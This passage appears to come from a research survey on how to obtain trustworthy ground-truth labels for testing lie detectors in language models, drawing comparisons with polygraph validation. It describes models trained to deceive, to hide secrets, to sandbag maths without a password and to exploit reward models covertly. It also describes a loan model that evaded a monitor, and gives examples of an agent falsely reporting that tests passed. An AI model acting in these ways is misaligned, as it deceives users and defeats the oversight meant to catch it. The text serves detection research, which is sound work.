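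For example, if 60 answers in 1,000 moved towards the user's opinion and 50 moved away from it, the rule would count 60 lies, although the opinion might explain only about ten of the changes. Hopkins and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about each case. About 25% of the labels changed, but they still found their best labels difficult to trust.

The number of lies also depends on the wording researchers use to pressure a model. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often three small models abandoned correct answers under pressure, using a standard script and 12 alternatives by two writers. On average, the alternatives lowered the rate by 13 percentage points for one model, 22 for another and 29 for the third. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 points above it. Only 23 to 37 questions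 per model were suitable for the comparison, so these figures are rough. Still, they suggest that the share of lies on a test like MASK reflects how a model responds to particular prompts more than a general tendency to lie.

### Whether the model takes the scenario to be real

An answer that contradicts a model's belief isn't a lie if the model is writing fiction. Ren and colleagues tried to keep fiction out of MASK by rejecting silly examples, obvious role-play and placeholder names such as John Doe. Smith and colleagues tested whether models found the resulting scenarios convincing.

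They showed three Google models the system prompts from MASK, which are the background instructions that come before a user's message, and asked each model whether it would be likely to meet such a prompt in real use. They asked the same question about system prompts that developers had written for real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, was more likely to accept the MASK prompts as realistic.

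A yes/no question about realism might itself raise suspicion, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the most likely job of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often answered AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom did for the real prompts.

These results show that Gemini can recognise MASK prompts as artificial, but not that it does so while answering them. Smith and colleagues concede that a model may not consider how realistic a scenario is until someone asks. A model that recognises a test may also still believe that someone could be misled. For example, it could suspect that a researcher wrote the prompt and try to make that researcher believe something false.

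When Smith and colleagues followed MASK scenarios with "You can stop roleplaying now" and a question about the model's identity, Gemini almost always said that it was Gemini. This fits the idea that it had been playing a part. But playing a part can involve deception. An undercover detective who gives his real name after an operation was still deceiving people during it.

The comparison with human acting has limits too. An actor has his own beliefs, which he returns to after the play. A language model first learns to continue text by all kinds of writers, and its developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant. It is unclear whether that assistant is the model's real character or just the role it plays most often. If it is just a role, the question of whether the model "really" meant to deceive someone may not have a clear answer.

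### When the prompt changes the belief

A prompt can also change what the model believes, so its answer under pressure may be sincere. Smith and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini a system prompt that presented it as Qwen, a model from Alibaba. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, the usual method would label the answer a lie, because Gemini gives its real name without that prompt.

The instruction to stop roleplaying, which worked after MASK prompts, rarely worked here. Gemini continued to identify as Qwen unless the researchers questioned it at length with convincing evidence or used contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training. Gemini readily returned to its own identity when the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", and also after playing an implausible character. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had probably changed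 Gemini's belief about itself.

They considered whether Gemini was only following its system prompt, and rejected this because it dropped the pretence so easily in the other versions. But a model that was only following instructions could have behaved the same way. An instruction to stop roleplaying cancels an instruction to pretend, but it doesn't clearly cancel a statement that the model is Qwen, since nobody had described that as roleplaying. The experiment shows that a contradiction between two conversations can have an explanation other than lying, but it is weaker evidence about which explanation is right in this case.

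Beliefs about ordinary facts can change too. If a user insists that a drug is safe and mentions a new trial, the model might give in to please the user, or it might reasonably revise its opinion. *BeliefScope* (2026) tries to separate the effects of evidence and pressure, which earlier tests did not distinguish when a prompt contained both. Ren and colleagues anticipated this problem and excluded prompts that claim new evidence for the false answer. Their rule should prevent this problem in many of the factual cases in MASK, but it is less clear that it does so when the prompt gives the model a new job and employer.

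Hopkins and colleagues accept that some of their labels may be wrong because a model's beliefs may change with context. For example, a model playing a company's press officer might hold different beliefs about a product recall while playing the part. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise changes of context instead of lies.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 "lies" in a test set are really changes of belief. A flawless lie detector would flag only the other 70, so its sensitivity would appear to be 70%. A detector that flagged every press officer, honest or not, would score 100%. Its false positives would show up only if the test set also contained honest press officers.

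Hopkins and colleagues found results consistent with detectors learning something of this kind. They trained versions of Gemma 3 to judge whether a reply was a lie. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking an untrained model. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The role-play labels may have been wrong, or they may have been right and the detectors had learned only the surface features of factual lies.

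### Leaving intent aside

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) chose a narrower target for Liars' Bench. They count a reply as a lie if the model states something it believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. The benchmark contains replies from four open models and varies the reason for lying and the subject of the lie.

In one group of replies, the model follows instructions to deceive. In two other groups, the user puts the model under pressure by announcing a harmful purpose. In the first of these, the model answers a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings. In the second, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* explains, the model lies by denying that it knows the answer. A setting called the convincing game inspired the experiment with Gemini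 and Qwen, and further settings use models trained to hide something.

Kretschmar and colleagues tried existing detectors on the collection, including probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They also tried a method that asks the model unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a telltale pattern in the answers. According to *Did you lie?*, both had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) close to the chance level of 50% in many settings. The detectors may be poor, but wrong labels would also lower their scores.

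Cooney and colleagues found reason to suspect the labels in one setting, which uses multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to making weapons. They checked the answer key using a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model judged the marked answer wrong for 20% of the questions, found several correct or ambiguous answers for 8%, and found no correct answer for 2%. The researchers' own spot checks suggested a similar error rate.

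If the answer key is wrong, a model that departs from it under pressure may be telling the truth. Cooney and colleagues' checker disagreed with the key in 13% of Llama 3.3 70B's honest examples and 34% of those labelled as lies. The rate may be higher among the labelled lies because models change their answers more often when the key is doubtful, and those changes are labelled as lies. If the checker were always right and all of those 34% were true statements, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the labelled lies. The checker also makes mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller, and Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much it matters.

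### What the narrower target gains

Labelling is easier when researchers leave intent aside, because they don't have to establish why a model gave a false answer. Known falsehoods are also much easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues agree that the approach is promising. They point out that a model must be able to state a known falsehood to deceive strategically, so a good detector of known falsehoods should also catch strategic lies.

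That argument doesn't cover a model that misleads people by leaving something out, as the trading agent did with its tip. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and applying the detector to its replies. A direct question about the tip would force the agent to admit having it, refuse to answer, or state a falsehood that the detector could catch.

The target also includes falsehoods that don't deceive anyone. Gemma's wrong answer to the virus question may be one example, since Gemma immediately admitted that it chose the wrong letter deliberately. But Smith and colleagues mention that Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user and couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer, in which case a more capable model might have left it out. We can't tell which explanation is right from a label based only on the letter.

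It is still unclear whether a model trained to answer wrongly when a cue appears knows that its answer is false or has learned that the cue changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line that a model writes as fiction is false in the relevant sense.

Researchers also disagree about when the model must hold the belief. Cooney and colleagues require it to know, in the same conversation, that its statement is false. They say that Kretschmar and colleagues accept a contradictory belief held in any context. When Gemini says that it is Qwen, it is lying under the looser rule because it knows in other contexts that it is Gemini, but under the stricter rule it is lying only if it still knows this after reading the prompt. The stricter rule fits the ordinary meaning of lying better, but it requires evidence from the conversation in which the model's own answers are least trustworthy.

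### Two accounts of what a belief is

What would count as such evidence depends on what a belief is. Some philosophers hold that a belief is an internal structure that represents something and plays the right role in thought and action. If so, researchers might find a model's beliefs by examining its activations. Smith and colleagues prefer the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps us predict its behaviour. For example, we say a dog believes there is food on the table because this explains why it is climbing onto a chair.

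The two accounts usually agree about well-known facts. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked and, in an example from Ren and colleagues, will give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital. It probably also has some internal representation of the fact. Researchers can establish what a model believes about many plain facts with reasonable confidence, at least when it has no reason to hide its belief.

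Describing a program as having beliefs and goals can help predict its behavior even when nothing inside the program corresponds to that description. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that has stored a reply to every possible question in an enormous table. Its replies might follow a deceptive pattern, and crediting it with beliefs and goals might help someone predict them, but a probe could not detect new lies from the way the table stores its entries. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind, although no part of the program represents the attack. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that researchers need to work out how describing a model as deceptive relates to its mechanisms before they can rely on those mechanisms to detect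 deception.

A practical problem for the representational account is identifying the right representation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested early probes meant to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes failed after changes as simple as adding "not" to the statements. Even a probe that passed such tests might track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people make a claim.

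*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested for one such substitute, what the user expects to hear. It placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so the true statements went against the instruction. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on these statements and on false answers given to please a user. The signal they used was common to several subjects but did not reliably match the truth when the truth differed from what the user expected.

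Dennett's account is hard to apply to language models for a different reason. We can infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a good idea of what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows what goals to attribute to a language model, if it has any, so many combinations of beliefs and goals could explain the same answer. A chatbot's behaviour also consists almost entirely of statements. If it says that a bridge opened in 1937 in one conversation and in 1932 in another, it has taken no other action that shows which date it believes.

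### Testing stated beliefs against choices

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studied models that make decisions, using many responses to infer a model's underlying belief about each case. For the best models, a single question asking for a probability recovered over 90% of that belief's predictive power. For weak models it recovered considerably less, and their inferred beliefs were also less coherently related to their actions. This supports the neutral-prompt half of the MASK method, at least for capable models. It doesn't show that a model still holds the belief when a later prompt gives it a reason to say something else.

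*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices. If it is, it should already reflect all the model's information about the outcome that is relevant to the decision. Adding the model's choice to the stated probability should then not improve a prediction of the outcome, and researchers can check this by predicting the outcome with and without the choice.

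Suppose a model reads 200 patients' files, gives every patient a 30% chance of having an infection, and recommends antibiotics for 100 of them. Later tests show that 45 of those 100 had an infection, and 15 of the other 100 did. The stated probability was right on average, since 60 of the 200 were infected. But the recommendations separated more likely cases from less likely ones, so the model used information in its recommendations that it left out of its stated probabilities.

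Failing this test is strong evidence that the model's choices weren't based on what it stated, provided that its decisions follow from beliefs and goals at all. Passing is weaker evidence that they were, because a model that chose at random would also pass. Failing also doesn't prove that the model lied, since it might be unable to express what it knows as a number. The approach is still useful because it can supply evidence from the same conversation as the suspected lie. For example, if a travel agent model tells a customer that a flight is full and then books a seat on it for someone else, researchers can use the booking as evidence of what it believed, without assuming that it remembers an answer from a neutral conversation.

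### Why a probe cannot certify the labels for another probe

Text-only test sets offer few choices like these, and reading the belief from the model's activations instead requires a probe whose accuracy nobody can measure without already knowing what the model believes. If researchers used this probe to find statements that the model believes to be false, labeled them as lies, and tested a second, lie-detecting probe on them, the labels would be only as accurate as the first probe.

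If the two probes make the same mistakes, the test will not reveal them. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes strongly track features other than truth, including how likely the model was to produce a response. Suppose a model makes 1,000 false statements, 500 of them lies and 500 sincere mistakes. Suppose also that both probes react only to unusual wording, which occurs in 200 of the lies and 200 of the mistakes.

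| Standard of comparison | Lies flagged | Mistakes cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belief probe's labels | 400 of 400 | 600 of 600 | 100% | 100% |
| What the model believed | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 40% | 60% |

The lie probe appears perfect, although it flags lies and honest mistakes at the same rate. A different pair of probes with the same flaw would give the same result, so agreement between several probes is weak evidence unless there is reason to think they would fail in different ways.

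The circularity extends beyond probes. Smith and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test sets only from lies they can already detect, and those may be easier for other detectors too. Studies that use police files have a similar problem, because the guilty suspects they include are mostly those the polygraph has already caught.

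This can inflate the results even if every label is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 lies, half of them easy to expose and half well hidden. A belief check confirms 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hidden ones, and a lie detector catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hidden ones. The detector's true sensitivity is 60%. But 400 of the 500 confirmed lies are easy ones, so the measured sensitivity would be 78%.

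Researchers can reduce the problem by confirming beliefs with a different kind of evidence from the kind the detector uses. Cooney and colleagues recommend checking that a belief shows up in several contexts, and avoiding cases where the false answer could be a reflex. They also warn that the check can change the belief. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does little harm, but supplying part of the answer might create the belief.

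Using different kinds of evidence makes shared mistakes less likely, but the sample still lacks the hidden lies. Cooney and colleagues suspect that lies one method can expose may also be easier for the remaining methods to detect, and they call for research on how strong this effect is. Meanwhile, researchers can look for evidence in how the model came to have the belief. For example, they can train it to hold a particular belief, though they then have to check that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of giving certain answers.

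## Planted liars and models trained to deceive

Researchers can plant a secret and see whether a detector finds it, rather than trying to work out what someone already believes. An agency could send trained liars through its own polygraph screening, and AI researchers can train a secret into a model. Either way, the researchers know the secret before the test begins. They still have to ask whether the planted liar resembles the liars they want to catch and, if it is a model, whether the training produced a belief at all.

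### Actors in real screening

The National Research Council described how an agency could train actors to be deceptive or truthful and send them to its polygraph examiners as applicants for sensitive jobs. Suppose the agency sends in 40 actors who are hiding an invented foreign contact, and the examiners fail 24 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, give or take about 15 percentage points. The agency can label these cases without confessions, and the examiners are doing their normal work, in which nearly everyone they meet is honest.

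This design tests examiners under realistic conditions, but an actor has much less to lose than a spy. He won't go to prison if he fails, so his reactions may be closer to those of a volunteer in a mock theft.

The Council also suggested showing the examiner dummy tracings instead of the genuine charts. These might come from someone in another room who was listening to the same questions. Suppose examiners are right about 75 of 100 people when they see the genuine charts and 70 of 100 when they see a stranger's. The bodily measurements would then have added only about five percentage points, and the rest of the accuracy would have come from the interview, the background file and guesswork. A real study would need more than 100 people in each group, because at that size the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points.

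Investigators could keep the genuine responses to guide later interrogations. That would reassure an agency worried about missing a spy, but it would bring back verification bias if researchers relied on what the interrogations uncovered.

The Council also suggested a study of real liars. Blind scorers would read the charts of confessed spies whom investigators had caught without the polygraph, mixed with the charts of randomly chosen people from the same screening programmes. This avoids crediting the polygraph with cases it helped to solve, but it can bias the result against it. Suppose 20 spies take the test. Twelve fail and are exposed as a result, and defectors later name four of the eight who passed. The sample will contain only those four, so a test that caught 60% of spies will appear to have caught none. The Council thought researchers could limit this selection problem partly by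 interpreting such a study narrowly.

### Filing the results away

Under Lykken's proposal, the FBI would act on none of its polygraph results, and a panel would establish the truth later. This would use real suspects and real crimes, but it would leave many cases unsolved. Without the interrogations that follow a failed test, the panel would have fewer confessions and depend more on other evidence. In the Army study by Krapohl and colleagues, only 89 of the 238 guilty people had evidence against them besides a confession. The solved cases might still be unusual, for example if careless criminals both leave more evidence and react more strongly to the questions. But the test result would no longer affect which cases entered the study.

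As Krapohl and colleagues objected, the FBI was unlikely to stop using its tests, but an agency could lose less information by withholding only a random tenth of the results from investigators. In the Army programme, that would have meant withholding about 335 results over two years, and investigators could have used the other 3,000 as usual.

The National Research Council found no field experiments of this kind in the research on polygraph accuracy, and gave several reasons. Testing people without letting the examiners know which method they were using would take a large staff and possibly purpose-built rooms. Independent evidence of the truth may be too expensive to collect, or may not exist. Examiners and agencies that trust the polygraph may think it unethical to withhold its results, and mistakes during an experiment could lead to lawsuits.

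The Council pointed out that medical researchers had faced similar obstacles and learned to overcome or limit many of them. It still doubted that a definitive trial of the polygraph would ever be possible, partly because people assigned to deceive might drop out more often than other participants. It presented its designs as examples of what a research programme might include, not as recommendations.

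### Planting a false belief in a model

AI researchers can plant secrets in models much more easily than in people, because they can retrain a copy of a model as often as they like. They deliberately train some models to show a fault and call them model organisms, after the mice and flies that biologists study. Training such a model on synthetic documents is one way to give it a known belief.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to plant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers started with a detailed description of a world where the false fact was true. A language model then wrote and revised textbook passages, news articles and academic papers set in that world. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text, much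 as in its original training. They included the web pages to stop Llama from bringing up the planted fact in unrelated conversations.

The researchers know which documents they used. To find out whether the model believed the planted fact, they tested whether it used the fact, defended it and represented it internally as true.

The researchers first gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but the prompt didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the fact for four turns. Finally, they applied probes trained to tell true statements from false ones.

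The planted facts usually passed the tests. Models used them in indirectly related tasks and often defended them when challenged. The probes classified most of the planted claims as true and the original facts as false. A model given the false fact only in its prompt also did well on many of these tasks and on the probes, but it often gave up the claim under pressure. So a model's use of a fact is not enough to show that the model believes it.

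Less plausible facts were harder to plant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained probes specifically to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probes may have picked up on that.

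Planting a belief could be useful for testing lie detectors because it lets testers distinguish lies from honest mistakes. However, the labels can be trusted only if the planting worked.

| Model's answer | If the planting worked | If it failed |
|---|---|---|
| "450°F" | Honest mistake | Known falsehood |
| "350°F" | Lie, although it is true | Honest and correct |

Suppose researchers plant 100 facts and, for each one, collect one answer labeled honest and one labeled a lie. If the planting failed for 20 facts, both labels will be wrong for those facts. A perfect lie detector would then appear to miss 20 of the 100 answers labeled as lies and to raise false alarms on 20 of the 100 labeled as honest.

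Smith and colleagues conclude that planting beliefs with synthetic documents doesn't avoid the problem of establishing what a model believes, because researchers have to check a planted belief in much the same way as any other. If researchers keep only the planted facts that pass the checks, they will also end up mostly with plausible ones.

Ideally, researchers could switch a belief on and off in the same model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents with the relevant false fact placed in a tagged section of its prompt. This worked better than telling an ordinary model the fact, but the belief was weaker than one planted by training on documents alone and did not withstand repeated challenges.

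### Models that keep a secret

A model that believes a planted fact still has no reason to lie about it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret and to deny knowing it.

For one of these models, the researchers collected 500 examples of first-person questions on subjects such as health, where the right answer depends on the user's gender. In one version, every answer suited a woman, although nothing in the text identified the user as one. Further examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers know that they trained the model on those answers and denials, but they infer that it worked out that the user is female and that it knows this when it says it has no information.

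There is good evidence that the model learned the secret. On new two-choice questions that depended on gender, it did about as well as an untrained copy that had the gender in its prompt. The evidence about the denials is weaker. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and that the secret appeared in the model's activations in only some of those replies. A lie detector that found nothing in the others would not necessarily be wrong.

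The researchers used a smaller model as an auditor to test whether the secrets could be discovered. One of the most effective methods was to start the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish the sentence. With such methods, the auditor identified the user's gender correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did equally well with a model that followed encoded instructions and denied having them. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less.

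These figures measure how often an auditor can extract a secret, not how well an auditor can tell a dishonest denial from an honest one. The way researchers plant a secret can also affect the results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the gender model, and another model that gives hints about a secret word, only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased both models' activations towards their secrets and made methods that read activations look unrealistically good on the secret-word model. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated material as secret material.

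### Hiding an objective from other researchers

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which one team trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it.

The objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. According to Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, the team planted this objective by first training the model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide its reasons for doing so.

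The model never practised exploiting the other five flaws, so the team could test whether it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Tests on unfamiliar cases suggested it had. But a model can follow a general pattern without being able to describe it. If it doesn't know it has the objective, its denial is false but not a lie. Wang and colleagues think the model is in some sense aware of the objective, but are unsure how well the model understands it. So they don't know what score a perfect lie detector would get.

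### Anthropic's set of dishonest models

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested lie detectors on the model from the auditing game and two other models trained to lie or conceal something. They also used two settings where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training, gives false answers under pressure.

One of the trained models follows instructions written in a simple cipher and denies knowing about them. It also follows coded instructions that it never saw in training, so it must be able to read the cipher. This is unusually direct evidence of what the model knows, though its denials might still be automatic.

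The other trained model solves maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password. The researchers trained Claude to imitate a stronger model when the password was present and a weaker one when it was absent. If the model solves a problem with the password, they know it can solve that problem. A wrong answer without the password is less clearly a lie, because the model learned to imitate a weaker model whose wrong answers were presumably its best attempts.

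Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognised its errors by having it write the user's next message. The imaginary user called wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but also called correct ones wrong 40% of the time. The gap suggests that the model often has some information about which answers are wrong, but doesn't show that it uses this information when it answers.

The researchers' simplest detector quoted each exchange back to the model and asked whether it contained any falsehoods. It worked surprisingly well, with an average AUC of 0.82 across the five settings. Extra honesty training and a prompt asking for honest answers together raised this to 0.88. Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest gave only 0.54, and the researchers abandoned truth probes after poor early results.

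These scores may not hold for a model that is trying to avoid detection. The researchers trained the models to lie about particular things, but not to defend those lies when the same question came up in another form. Wang and colleagues also say they could not always be confident in their labels, even in such artificial settings.

### A reflex or a strategy

A model trained to deceive may have learned only a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that Pacchiardi and colleagues trained in a 2023 study to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The answers would mislead Alice, and the researchers know what caused them. But the model is probably responding to the name without trying to influence what Alice believes.

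Smith and colleagues call this conditioned deception and compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. They contrast it with a poker player who bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe her and fold. She would play differently if she thought her opponent had seen her cards. Her bluff is strategic deception because it depends on what she thinks her opponent believes.

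This suggests a counterfactual test, in which researchers change what the listener knows and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. The table applies the same idea to true/false questions from Alice.

| Change to the scenario | Model with a reflex | Model trying to mislead Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has already read the correct answer | Answers wrongly | Has little reason to answer wrongly |
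| Bob asks on Alice's behalf, without naming her | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly if it finds out who will read the answer |
| Alice says she will choose the opposite of whatever the model says | Answers wrongly | Answers correctly |

The case where Alice plans to do the opposite of what the model says is especially useful, because a model aiming to make her wrong would have to tell her the truth. If the model answers wrongly in 95 of 100 ordinary conversations and in 94 of 100 of these, a reflex explains its wrong answers better than an intent to deceive.

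Neither passing nor failing the test is conclusive. A model might have the goal of misleading Alice but fail to work out what her plan implies. It might also treat the strange scenario as a game. A model that passes could have learned a more complicated reflex, particularly if its training included similar cases.

It can also be hard to tell a reflex from a strategy when the behaviour looks sophisticated. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because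 the training task was so narrow, but they say only further investigation could settle the question.

Researchers can misjudge a detector if they mix reflexive falsehoods and strategic lies in one test set. If the set contains 80 reflexive falsehoods and 20 strategic lies, a detector that catches every strategic lie but no reflexive falsehoods will score 20%, while one that does the reverse will score 80%.

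### When a model hides its belief too well

Models trained to lie often admit it when asked. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' deception isn't very strategic. It also makes the models poor tests of a lie detector, since asking "Did you just lie to me?" would catch them. Researchers can train a model to stop admitting its lies, but this removes the behaviour that would have shown what it believes. Confirming that the training planted a belief therefore gets harder as the model gets better at hiding it.

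Researchers could check for the belief before training the model to hide it, but they would have to assume that the training left the belief intact. They could instead check after reversing that training, but in *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues warn that the reversal could put the belief back into a model that had lost it.

Smith and colleagues see a partial solution in using secrets that also affect how the model does other tasks, such as the user's gender. A model can deny knowing that the user is a woman but still reveal in other tasks that it knows. This requirement limits which secrets researchers can use, and the model might still be role-playing.

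Cooney and colleagues used this approach in 2026. They first surveyed seven families of trained models released by other researchers and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers had mostly checked that the models showed the intended behaviour, because they had built them to test auditing methods, not lie detectors.

They then trained 13 models of their own, using the open models Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some flattered Anthropic researchers, some invented academic citations, and some deliberately did badly at maths in English. One model's secret was again that the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender, although it had just written in its reasoning that it knew and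 should deny it.

On new tasks that encouraged but did not require using gender, these models behaved as intended 60% to 78% of the time. The models Cywiński and colleagues trained did worse on the same kind of test, although they had passed their developers' own checks. They may have learned to answer certain questions for a woman without forming a more general belief about the user. They were also smaller and older, so they may just have been worse at applying what they had learned.

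Cooney and colleagues paired questions about each secret with similar questions that the model had no reason to lie about. For example, the model would be lying if it denied knowing the user's gender, but telling the truth if it denied knowing her hair colour. A detector therefore can't succeed just by flagging every denial. The table shows the median balanced accuracy on the trained liars, where 0.50 is chance.

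| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the reasoning | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Pattern of answers to unrelated yes/no questions | 0.50 |

When Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models to lie, the median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. The detector that read the reasoning held up best on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

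To find out why the other detectors did worse, the researchers put the gender secret in the original models' prompts instead of training it in. The two weakest detectors failed on the prompted models too, so they may not suit this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well when the secret was in the prompt and failed only when it was trained in. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the training itself disrupts the probe. But the prompt also told the model to deny its secret, and the probe may have been detecting that instruction.

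Training may also have turned the denials into a reflex, leaving no lie to detect. The written reasoning suggests otherwise, since it includes the secret and the plan to deny it. But Cooney and colleagues trained the models on that reasoning as well as on the denials, and they acknowledge that it could be a habit too. So they also tested the models on new tasks, where the secret affected the answer but nobody asked about it.

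## Reasoning text, AI confessions and action logs as evidence of lying

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought sometimes contains a plan to mislead someone. Researchers can also ask a model afterwards whether it lied, or compare what it said with a log of what it did. These sources can provide ground-truth labels for lies that nobody requested or planted. But a model may leave its plan out of its written reasoning, deny a lie it told, or confess to one it didn't tell. A log records a model's actions but not the reasons for them.

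### A written plan to mislead

Suppose a coding agent writes in its reasoning that the tests keep failing and that it will say they passed so that the user accepts the work. It then tells the user they passed. The reasoning supplies almost everything a truth label has to record: that the agent had the correct information in the same conversation, what it wanted the user to believe, and why. Researchers don't have to ask about the tests in a separate conversation, as MASK does with its facts, and assume that the belief carried over.

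Smith and colleagues considered such cases generally unambiguous and thought labels based on reasoning text were sound for 2025 models. However, the model may be writing a character's thoughts, or its developers may have trained it to produce that reasoning, as Cooney and colleagues did with their trained liars. But if a model plans to deceive during an ordinary task and then carries out the plan, researchers are unlikely to get better evidence of deception from text alone.

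Reasoning that contains no plan to deceive is much weaker evidence of honesty than a written plan is of lying, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Smith and colleagues call deception "non-verbal" when a reader cannot easily find it in the reasoning. They point out that anyone who labels transcripts from reasoning text alone will label all non-verbal deception as honest.

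It is hard to know how often models deceive without reasoning about it in writing. Smith and colleagues observed in 2025 that models were much less capable when they couldn't reason in writing, and that the most sophisticated known cases of AI deception all involved written reasoning. This suggests that complicated schemes needed a written plan. But as they acknowledge, researchers may have no way to measure deception that models don't write down, so the known cases could be a biased sample. The argument also applies less well to simple lies, such as falsely claiming that some tests passed, because they take very little planning.

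### What happens to the lies without a written plan

In the invented example below, a detector reads 3,000 transcripts. The model is deceptive in 1,000 of them and states its intent in 600 of those.

| | Transcripts | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, intent stated | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| Deceptive, intent not stated | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| Honest | 2,000 | 40 (2%) |

The detector catches 730 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts, so its true sensitivity is 73%. A researcher who labels transcripts from the reasoning text identifies only 600 as deceptive. The detector caught 570 of those, so the researcher reports a sensitivity of 95%. The researcher also counts the other 400 as honest, so 160 correct detections are recorded as false alarms.

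| | Labels from reasoning text | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 73% |
| Specificity | 92% | 98% |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 95% |

As in the polygraph confession formula, the sensitivity figure is too high because the labeled lies are the ones easiest for the detector to catch. The error in specificity is different because polygraph researchers usually leave out suspects whose guilt nobody established, whereas here the unidentified lies stay in the sample, mislabeled as honest. If the developers then retrain the detector to remove its 200 apparent false alarms, they will mostly teach it to ignore lies.

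These labels can also lead researchers to choose the wrong detector. Suppose a second detector catches 80% of deceptive transcripts, whether or not they state the intent, and flags 2% of honest ones. It catches 800 lies, 70 more than the first detector. But the labels count 320 of those correct detections as false alarms, which lowers its measured specificity to 85%. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, and both figures are lower than the first detector's.

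Smith and colleagues' main objection to labelling from reasoning text is that a language model or probe could score well just by responding to written statements about deceiving people, and nobody could tell from the labels that it misses all other lies. Hiding the reasoning from a detector that reads text would stop it from simply finding the stated plan, but the test would still include only lies that come with a stated plan.

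### How much reasoning text reveals now

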